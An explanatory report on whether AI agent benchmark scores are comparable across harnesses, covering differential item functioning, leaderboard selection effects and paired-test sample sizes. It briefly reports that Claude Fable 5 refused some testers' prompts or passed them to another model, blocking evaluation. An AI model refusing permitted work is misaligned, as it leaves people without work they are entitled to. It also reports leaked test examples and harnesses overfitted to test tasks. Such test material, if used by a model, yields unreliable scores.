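Psychometricians disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* treats two questionnaires about children as its groups, as an evaluator would treat two harnesses. It omits the test for strict invariance because unequal error variances don't affect comparisons of average levels. But Wu, Li and Zumbo consider strict invariance necessary for comparability, and Meredith argues that fairness in hiring and admissions depends on it.

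Whether scores from two harnesses are comparable depends on how they will be used. Suppose a model's expected score is 60 in both harnesses, and a rule takes effect if it scores at least 70 in a single run. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points in one harness and 10 in the other, the model reaches 70 about 2% of the time in the first and 16% in the second. This difference matters for decisions based on one run, but someone who averages many runs can mostly ignore it.

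### Tasks that are easier in one harness

Most agent tasks are pass or fail. A straight line is a poor description of the chance of passing, which can't go below 0 or above 1, so analysts use an S-shaped logistic curve and often examine one task at a time. A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able models from two groups have different chances of solving it. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, give the formal condition, which for two harnesses labelled 0 and 1 is

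$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta, h = 1) \neq P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta, h = 0)$$

where $X_i = 1$ means that the model solved task $i$.

The number of points a harness adds to a benchmark score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the harness. For example, a model might solve half of the coding tasks and half of the web tasks in a benchmark with 60 coding tasks and 40 web tasks. If a second harness adds a browser that raises the model's success on web tasks to 80% and leaves coding unchanged, the total score rises from 50% to 62%. With 90 coding tasks and 10 web tasks, the same browser would raise the score only to 53%. A harness can also change which tasks the model solves without changing the total, if the model gains as many web tasks as it loses coding tasks.

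DIF is uniform if the task is easier in the same harness at every level of ability. It is non-uniform if the advantage passes from one harness to the other as ability rises. For example, long planning instructions might help a weak model and get in the way of a strong one. Truong and Koyejo describe a logistic regression that tests for both:

$$\log \frac{P(X_i = 1)}{P(X_i = 0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \theta + \beta_2 h + \beta_3 (\theta \times h)$$

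A nonzero $\beta_2$ indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero $\beta_3$ indicates that the harness's effect varies with ability.

The left side of this equation is in log-odds, and the choice of scale affects whether a harness seems to favour some models over others. Suppose a harness adds 2 to the log-odds for every model. A model that solved 50% of the tasks now solves 88%, and a stronger one goes from 73% to 95%. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7, although $\beta_3$ is zero. The harness seems to favour weaker models in percentages only because the stronger one was already closer to the maximum.

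The most common test for DIF, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts agents into bands by total score and compares the two groups within each band:

$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

Of the $N_k$ agents in band $k$, $A_k$ solved the task with the browser and $B_k$ failed, while $C_k$ solved it without the browser and $D_k$ failed. If 8 of 10 agents in a band solved a task with the browser and 5 of 10 solved it without, the odds of success are 4 to 1 with the browser and 1 to 1 without it, so the odds ratio for that band is 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF).

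### Anchor tasks and partial invariance

Using the total score to measure ability causes a problem when a harness affects many tasks. In the browser example, the model's total rises to 62%, so the procedure matches it with more capable models that score 62% without a browser. Those models solve about 62% of the coding tasks, while the model with the browser still solves 50%. The coding tasks therefore appear harder in the browser harness, even though the harness did not change their difficulty.

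Analysts can avoid this by estimating ability only from anchor tasks, which work the same way in both harnesses. Even the coding tasks may not qualify, because a browser might let an agent find a published fix online. Analysts can instead choose anchors from the data by repeatedly dropping the tasks with the most DIF and re-estimating ability from the rest. This fails if a harness makes every task easier by a similar amount, because the results then look the same as those of more capable models.

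Running the same models in both harnesses avoids that difficulty. Anchors are most useful when different models ran in different harnesses, as on many leaderboards. A few models that ran in both could serve a similar purpose by showing how much the harness changes scores, if it affects the other models in the same way.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* requires its four anchor questions to have equal loadings but allows their thresholds to differ. Equal loadings alone would not be enough to compare levels across harnesses. The plain and lenient harnesses have equal loadings, yet the weak model still ties the strong one. At least one anchor must also have the same intercept across harnesses to fix a common starting point.

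If some tasks work the same way in both harnesses and others don't, the benchmark has partial invariance. The analyst keeps the intercepts and loadings equal for the tasks that match and lets the others differ. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, examined this question with mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and treated full or partial invariance as the basis for a common scale. In the browser example, partial invariance would let an evaluator compare the coding ability of two models run in different harnesses, but not their total scores, because those still include the web tasks.

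DIF is sometimes worth keeping. Truong and Koyejo ask when it might reflect a real difference that a benchmark ought to capture. For example, the browser's advantage matters to a customer who will get the browser with the agent.

### What a test across harnesses would need

A direct test of invariance would run many models of widely varying ability in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and scoring. It would record the result for each task, because total scores can hide differential item functioning (DIF), and run each agent several times to measure the noise. The analyst would then fit a factor model to the results from all the harnesses at once and add the equality constraints one level at a time.

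If a constraint makes the model fit much worse, that level of invariance fails. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* uses Chen's cut-offs, under which the comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, may fall by no more than 0.01. According to the paper, the traditional chi-square test is sensitive to sample size. It can flag a trivial difference as significant in a large sample and miss a serious one in a small sample.

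Agent evaluations have small samples. Truong and Koyejo list results for 134 agents on 500 SWE-bench tasks, 128 agents on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 14 agents on 812 tasks from WebArena, a test of web navigation. Agents on the same list can use different harnesses, so the number of models tested in any one harness can be much lower. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points to the cost of a full agent run for every task.

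With 30 models, a standardised loading of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.8, even if each model's ability were known exactly, so an analyst could easily miss a harness that halved the loading. Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks also have 3,916 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate well from 30 models. Combining tasks into a few groups, such as web and coding, would reduce that number but could hide DIF within a group. Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited in Zheng and Yang's *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), found that standard item response methods can also be unreliable with few models.

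The models aren't independent either. Several may come from the same developer and share much of their training, so 30 models could provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody has defined the population of language models that a sample should represent, which is a more basic problem.

An evaluator with only a few models can run one of them repeatedly in two harnesses to see which tasks became easier for that model, without estimating its ability. Detecting a change in a task's loading requires models of different ability. Item response models with separate model and harness terms, and generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, can work with less data because they make stronger assumptions.

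### Tests on language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of measurement invariance across agent harnesses. The existing studies compare language models with people, or one group of models with another.

Sühr and colleagues argue that tests designed for people lack invariance for language models. One example is a personality question about being inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of an early GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. This comparison is weak evidence, because differences between runs of one model are more like noise than like differences between people. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that treating one model as a population is disputable.

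They also doubt that benchmarks are invariant between language models. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry, so training a model on law could raise its average without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, training in one harness could raise an agent's score in that harness more than in others, as happened with the *Orchard* models.

Zheng and Yang looked for DIF between five families of models, including Qwen and Llama, on five benchmarks of short questions. They had data on 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. For each question, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than the models' general pattern of results predicted. They then rescored the models using only the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using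 models from one half of the uploaders and rescored models from the other half.

The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of close pairs from different families (models that had started within one percentage point of each other) changed order, compared with a typical 11% to 25% on random subsets of the same size and mix. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed no effect beyond chance. Close pairs within a family also changed order more often than on random subsets, though by a smaller margin. No family gained consistently. Zheng and Yang can't rule out that some of the DIF reflects real differences in ability that their adjustment missed.

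*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) illustrates that problem with an audit of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic and, with a strict correction for multiple tests, found DIF in 13 of 398 items when it treated the benchmark as one scale. When it split the items into three groups by the kind of response they called for, only one item still showed DIF. Most of the apparent DIF seems to have come from combining different behaviours in one score. However, splitting items into groups could hide a harness effect. If a browser made all web tasks easier by the same amount, no task would stand out when an analyst examined the web tasks separately.

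In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They compared six possible structures for its six benchmarks and preferred one with a general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark, but some questions were still more closely related than any of the structures could explain. When they reranked the models by general ability alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top tenth.

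This is evidence about what the benchmarks measure, but not about invariance. Testing invariance would require comparing loadings and intercepts between groups. The large sample can also mislead, because many of the 4,000 entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, and the analysis has to allow for that.

### Stable rankings

Several models can finish in the same order in every harness even when the harness affects their scores, because a stable ranking is a weaker condition than invariance. In a one-factor model, a stable ranking requires only that every loading be positive. The plain, lenient and short-run harnesses all rank the strong model first, although they differ in intercept or loading. The rankings within each harness also aren't enough to compare a score from one harness with a score from another.

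A reversal is more informative. A single ability with positive loadings puts the models in the same order everywhere, apart from noise, so a real reversal means that something else also affects the scores. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across languages, has an apparent example:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 69.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
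| Opus's lead | +13.8 | −8.3 |

Opus may be better adapted to Claude Code, its native harness, or Codex may handle some of Opus's output badly. In a similar reversal, SWE-Lego fell below the original Qwen3-32B in OpenCode, mostly because of a parser. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also saw rankings change between the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, but they used only 15 tasks, so noise could explain some of the changes.

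*PolyWorkBench* calls GLM-5.1 "harness-invariant" because its scores in four harnesses were within 0.9 points of each other. This is a useful property, but it isn't measurement invariance, because GLM-5.1 could be solving different tasks in each harness. Measurement invariance also has to hold for all the models being compared, and it clearly didn't hold for Opus between Claude Code and Codex.

Sühr and colleagues accept that stable rankings have driven progress in machine learning. They cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the models' ranking stayed the same although their accuracies changed. They add that such stability depends on the models being trained on the same data. Commercial agents don't meet that condition, because developers train their models on different data.

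## What public leaderboards show, and what they cannot

Public leaderboards supply much of the evidence on how commercial agents compare, but this evidence is more observational than experimental. On many leaderboards, someone chose each model's harness, often because they expected the two to work well together. What we can infer about the models from a gap between two entries depends largely on who made that choice and why.

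### Who chooses the harness

SWE-bench's maintainers publish two kinds of results for the Verified tasks. Their full leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that generate several patches and then review them. To compare models, the maintainers run each one themselves in mini-SWE-agent, with a command line and no other tools. These shared-harness results are now the default view of Verified.

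Scale Labs did much the same on its SEAL leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, where it ran the models in SWE-agent, though with unequal turn limits. Its list for SWE-Bench Pro V2 mixes harnesses. Anyone can submit an agent to Terminal-Bench, so a model appears only in the harnesses people chose to submit it with.

Many newer boards pair each leading model with its developer's own product. The top of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, looks like this:

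| Model | Harness | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | 45.9% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Kimi Code | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Codex | 41.8% |
| Hunyuan Hy4 | Claude Code | 41.0% |

Six tasks separate first place from sixth, and chance alone gives each score a margin of about ±9 points. Even with thousands of tasks, we couldn't rank the four leading models from this table, because each ran in a different harness. The only pairs that share a harness are the two OpenAI models, which ran in Codex, and Opus 5.5 and Hy4, which ran in Claude Code. Comparing Opus with Hy4 has a further problem because Claude Code is Opus's native harness but not Hy4's.

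### Headline scores in the labs' own tables

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing it with rivals. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic copied its competitors' scores from their own publications and did not rerun the models. Such a table can unintentionally mix harnesses. *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, a personal blog post, combined the companies' Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had used the Codex harness and Anthropic had used Terminus-2, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point gap comes from the models.

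Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are much closer in a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the labs' documents, with Fable 5 at 84.3% and GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. Only the GPT-5.5 score is labeled with a harness, "with Codex CLI". The table also lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0%. Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and Digital Applied reports that in 20.9% of its trials the older Opus 4.8 took over the task after a safety refusal. The safeguards therefore seem to have lowered Fable's score by 3.7 points, about four times its lead over GPT-5.5.

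The current flagships are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some scores for the versions shortly before them are fairly solid, and others are hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor 7.8%. The 99.9% is in line with Astra's score using the custom adapter. If the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, the like-for-like gain is about 55 points rather than 92. That would still be a huge improvement. OpenAI also says that computer tasks now finish 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure reflects both the new model and an update to Codex.

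Fable 5.1 is the more solid case. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent plans and carries out a scientific investigation in a terminal, it scored 52.6%, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, with standard errors of at most 4.5 points, according to the software company Vellum. Anthropic ran both models, presumably in the same way. As a check on Anthropic's results, Vellum notes that Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses Claude Code, and 29.0% by Anthropic's own figure.

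### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest attempt to replace this patchwork is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from a team led at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at tasks at a cost of about $40,000. They first searched earlier work for the same models and benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the models in one harness. Judging by their list, these were SWE-bench and GAIA.

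HAL also calls its benchmark software a "harness". Most of the agents' own harnesses came from the benchmarks' creators, but Kapoor and colleagues also built a generalist one, in which the model acts by writing Python code, makes a new plan every four steps and stops after at most 200 steps. After they discarded one faulty harness, only three of the nine benchmarks had complete results for two harnesses, so the paper's evidence about harnesses comes from CORE-Bench, Online Mind2Web and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified.

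On the coding sample, the generalist harness was compared with SWE-agent, which gives the model special commands for editing code. The table includes eight of the twelve model configurations.

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | −12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | −24 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% | −34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | −42 |
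| o3 (medium effort) | 46% | 0% | −46 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 54% | 6% | −48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% | −22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | +6 |

HAL's page for *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)* confirms the fall from 46% to 12%. With 50 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about ±16 points, so chance can't explain it. But the fall is hard to call a typical harness effect, because nearly all of OpenAI's models drop sharply in the generalist harness, while Claude Opus 4.1 loses 12 points. According to the leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, o3 solved 23 tasks for $483 in SWE-agent but none for $586 in the generalist harness. A reader who saw only the generalist results would conclude that o3 can't fix bugs. The zero looks like a fault in how the model and the harness worked together, perhaps in how the agent submitted its patches.

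GPT-5 probably isn't at its best in SWE-agent either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The task sets differ, and OpenAI may have allowed more reasoning, but the same model has scored 12%, 46% and 75% on tasks from one benchmark.

Online Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Neither of its two harnesses fails outright, which makes the results easier to interpret. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use is a general browser-automation framework. Kapoor and colleagues say that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which is mostly consistent with the scores. All four Claude configurations gained 2 to 10 points in Browser-Use, while GPT-5, o3 and both settings of o4-mini lost 10 to 14. GPT-4.1 is an exception, with 30% in SeeAct and 36% in Browser-Use. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet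 4 by 42% to 37% in SeeAct but trails it by 32% to 40% in Browser-Use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic built either harness, so even a shared third-party harness can favour one developer's models.

Most of HAL's results are single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent is one of the few agents that HAL ran twice on the coding sample, and it solved 54% of the tasks in one run and 68% in the other. The paper reports 54%, the leaderboard's table shows the average of 61%, and the front page of Princeton University's *HAL* shows 68%. This 14-point gap is larger than the drop between harnesses that the table shows for Opus 4.1.

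The HAL team has since stopped adding new models and now focuses on measuring agents' reliability. HAL is therefore a good source on how harnesses affected the models of 2025, but not current ones.

### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. HAL used 45 papers and a harness called CORE-Agent, which contains instructions for this kind of work. In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with this harness, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%. Someone reading the leaderboard could have concluded that Anthropic's new model was worse at this work.

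Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then submitted a harness based on Claude Code. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78% with this harness. HAL's table for *CORE-Bench Hard* lists three other models with both this harness and CORE-Agent. For CORE-Agent, the figures below are the higher of each model's scores across two reasoning settings.

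| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 papers with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, too many to be due to chance. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer, but this compares single runs, and the model also scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent with high reasoning effort. The evidence that Claude Code is worse for Opus 4.1 is therefore weak, though it clearly didn't help that model as much as it helped Opus 4.5.

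Kapoor offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, in which case GPT-5 might gain little from it. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones, and any strong model should then gain from a harness with fewer instructions. Running GPT-5 in Claude Code would help decide between these explanations, but HAL ran Claude Code only on this benchmark and only with four Claude models.

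Opus 4.5's score later rose from 78% to 95% because of a manual review, not the harness. Carlini had noticed grading mistakes, such as answers marked wrong for tiny rounding differences. Kapoor's team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted eight more and removed one task that nobody could reproduce any longer. HAL's table has a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5, so the 95% is not comparable with any other entry.

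HAL's designers had assumed that one harness would serve all models about equally well. Kapoor writes that this assumption may no longer hold after this result, and calls on AI companies to disclose the harness used for each score.

### A leak that resembled a harness effect

HAL's page for GPT-5 lists two results on TAU-bench Airline, where an agent handles customers' flight bookings. GPT-5 scored 52% in a harness called TAU-bench Few Shot and 30% in the generalist one. This gap may not be another large harness effect, because the few-shot harness puts worked examples in the model's context, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test.

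The file came from the benchmark's official code. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on evaluations when they found the problem by having a language model read the agents' logs with a tool called Docent. They excluded the harness from their analysis. They could not have detected the problem from the scores alone, because good examples and leaked answers both raise accuracy. Any large gap between harnesses on a leaderboard could have the same cause, and ruling that out requires checking what the agents did.

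### Two wider estimates

Epoch AI found smaller differences for GPT-5 than HAL did. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. These are the widest gaps Epoch found, so a typical change of harness would move the scores less. The difference from HAL's 34 points for GPT-5 probably comes from which harnesses each group compared. HAL's included one in which o3 solved nothing, and including a harness that weak widens the range.

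Epoch also warns that how testers access a model can matter as much as the harness. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most testers use. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. HAL used the older interface for OpenAI's models, which Kapoor and colleagues list as a limitation, so part of the apparent harness effect in their data may come from the interface.

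Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, reanalysed HAL's data to ask whether models or harnesses matter more for what a user gets per dollar. They converted each accuracy to log-odds and predicted it from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. These two predictors accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted $R^2$ = 0.519). Adding a separate term for each harness improved the prediction more than adding one for each model.

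This does not establish that harnesses matter more than models for accuracy. The cost of a run depends on the price of the model's tokens, and in HAL's data Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the analysis accounts for cost first, it attributes some of the differences between models to cost. The result also depends on which harnesses are in the data. Gundlach and colleagues measure most of their harness effects against HAL's generalist harness, and point out that the other harnesses would have looked even better against a weaker baseline.

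They report that a specialised harness can sometimes reach the same accuracy as a generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that falling AI prices would take about two years to give the same saving. The comparison is between the cheapest ways of reaching a given score in each harness, which may involve different models. On HAL's coding sample, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% of tasks in SWE-agent for $4.72. The cheapest way to do at least that well in the generalist harness was Claude Haiku 4.5, at $65.31. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 2% in the generalist harness, so no recorded spending on that model there would have bought the same result.

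### How the selection of entries misleads

CORE-Bench also illustrates how empty cells can distort a comparison between harnesses. Claude Code's four entries average 57%, and CORE-Agent, which HAL ran with 24 models, averages about 26% over the twelve configurations in HAL's paper. The difference is 31 points, but the four models that ran in both harnesses scored an average of only 14 points higher in Claude Code. The rest, more than half of the apparent advantage, exists because nobody ran a weak model in Claude Code.

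Some leaderboard results are missing because of cost. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost $20,000. They also left the generalist harness on GAIA out of their main analysis because they hadn't run it with every model. From the other benchmarks, they concluded that generalist harnesses are much less accurate, yet the top three GAIA entries on HAL's front page all use the generalist harness. Company policy can also leave gaps. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and some testers withheld private questions because Anthropic's policy is to keep prompts for 30 days.

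Builders choose which models to pair with which harnesses, and they have little reason to publish pairings that work badly. The missing results are therefore not missing at random, and a statistical model that assumes they are could estimate them wrongly. Where every model from a lab appears only in that lab's harness, no adjustment can separate the effects of the model and the harness without further assumptions.

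Engineers also put more effort into some pairings of model and harness than others. Kapoor and colleagues found that harnesses often contain code for specific models. When OpenAI dropped the "stop" setting from o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses broke and had to be fixed. A model released after a harness is finished may therefore score badly because of problems that would take an afternoon to fix. Reasoning settings are also hard to match across models. In HAL, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Claude models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose what it means for its own.

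A builder who can see the test tasks may tune the harness to them, deliberately or not. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to be wary of customising a harness for each model. Gundlach and colleagues likewise suggest that HAL's specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. If so, the scores would overstate how well the agent does on new tasks of the same kind. Running both harnesses on CORE-Bench's second, undisclosed set of papers would be a good test for overfitting.

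Failed attempts mostly go unreported, and this inflates scores even when nobody tunes anything. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a harness that are all equally good, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the team submits the version that scored best, its score will on average be 4.6 points above its true level. Few boards record how many attempts came before an entry, though on GAIA's board Kapoor and colleagues counted 19 submissions with GPT-4.1 alone that their makers had labelled as tests. Boards can also add to the effect. A coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI gives the version number of each harness, which is good practice, but by default it displays the version that scored best.

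### Whether the rankings survive

Readers who only want to know which agent is better may not mind if all the scores are off by similar amounts. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), Franck Ndzomga, one of HAL's co-authors, studied how well results on a subset of a benchmark's tasks predict results on the full benchmark. When the harness changed, predictions of agents' scores got worse, but predictions of their order stayed fairly accurate.

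This result could make leaderboards cheaper to run, but it is weaker evidence about models because the paper ranks whole agents. Even if an agent kept its rank on every subset of tasks, its model could rank quite differently in another harness.

HAL's published scores can be used to check whether models rank in the same order under different harnesses. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for exact reversal. The correlation between the two harnesses' model rankings is about 0.7 on CORE-Bench (CORE-Agent and the generalist harness), 0.55 on the coding sample and 0.03 on Online Mind2Web (SeeAct and Browser-Use). On Online Mind2Web, a model's rank in one harness therefore barely predicts its rank in the other.

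Gundlach and colleagues also found that the stability of model rankings between harnesses varied widely by benchmark. Rankings on the science-coding benchmark SciCode hardly changed, while on GAIA any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order. The main text describes substantial reordering on most benchmarks, but the appendix says that most pairs of harnesses preserve the ranking moderately well. The paper highlights a negative correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which is based on four models. The scores in the table above give a correlation of −0.4, which changes to +0.5 when Opus 4.1 is excluded.

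Much of this spread follows from how different the models are to begin with. Suppose each score is the sum of a harness's average, a model's general level and an interaction, and ignore noise. If the levels have variance $\sigma_M^2$ across models and the interactions have variance $\sigma_I^2$, the correlation between the scores in two harnesses is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

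If interactions have a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation is 400/436, or 0.92, among models whose levels have a standard deviation of 20 points. Among a leading group with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 9/45, or 0.2. The interactions are the same size in both cases, but the leading models are so close together that a small interaction reorders them.

A leaderboard that covers models from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus can have a stable overall ranking even if the order at the top is arbitrary. On Online Mind2Web, all the SeeAct scores lie between 27% and 42%. On *Agents' Last Exam*, the top six are within five points, and a model-harness interaction a fraction of the size of the one HAL measured between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 would be enough to put any of them first.

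## Same model, different harness: paired comparisons and execution logs

The most direct way to measure a harness's effect on a score is to run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses. Because the weights and tasks are identical, a difference in scores can't come from who chose to pair which model with which harness. It can still come from chance, and many published comparisons are too small to rule that out.

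### How many tasks a comparison needs

In a paired comparison, most tasks have the same outcome in both harnesses, and only the rest show which harness did better. If the model solves $b$ tasks only in harness A and $c$ tasks only in harness B, out of $n$ in total, A's success rate exceeds B's by $(b-c)/n$. The usual test, McNemar's, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as $b$ to $c$ if each of these $b+c$ tasks were equally likely to favour either harness. Even if they all favour the same harness, there must be at least six of them for this probability to fall below the conventional 5% level.

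Small benchmarks rarely supply that many. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build whole code repositories from scratch, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in Codex and 12 in another harness. The gap is 18 percentage points, but even if only three tasks came out differently, all in Codex's favor, a split that uneven would arise by chance a quarter of the time. Results on this benchmark also change easily, because a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. Of 121 graded attempts that failed, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests.

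Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree, and $\delta$ the true difference between the harnesses. For an 80% chance of detecting $\delta$ at the 5% level, the number of tasks is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, from the normal distribution.

| True difference | Runs disagree on 10% | on 20% | on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
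| 3 points | 860 tasks | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

Pairing, or running the same tasks in both harnesses, greatly reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them. If a tester used different tasks in each harness and the model solved about half of them, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference would take nearly 1,600 tasks per harness.

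Two runs can disagree on many tasks even if nothing has changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing the setup. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating the run in the same harness also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. A harness can still affect the overall score even if changing it alters no more results than repeating a run does. Repeated runs tend to gain about as many passes as they lose, while a new harness may shift most of the altered results in the same direction.

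The disagreement rate can also be higher. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of single tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The score from one pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. Its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should make a model's output most repeatable. If tasks vary independently, the variance of a score is $d/2n$, where $d$ is the disagreement rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks therefore means that two identical runs disagree on about 22% of them, so 20% is not too high a rate to plan for.

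Repeated runs average out this noise. If noise caused all the disagreement, running 155 tasks four times in each harness would be as informative as running 620 tasks once.

### Native harnesses against shared ones

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests whether a model solves more tasks in its own developer's harness, as many developers assume. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, and both models in deepagents, a harness that works with many developers' models. The 80 tasks came from a private collection, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Sixty-one were faults in one company's code, and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Each agent attempted each task twice.

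Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its native harness and 50.0% in the shared one, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). For GPT-5.5, the difference was +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9). Arjmandi had calculated that the study could reliably detect differences of about 12 points or more. The results are evidence against a large native advantage on these tasks, but they don't rule out a difference of about 5 points in either direction.

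The choice of tasks makes the result harder to generalise. In a trial run on the full collection of 256 tasks, the two native agents got different results on 24. Arjmandi included all 24 in the final test of 80 tasks, so they make up 30% of the test but 9% of the collection.

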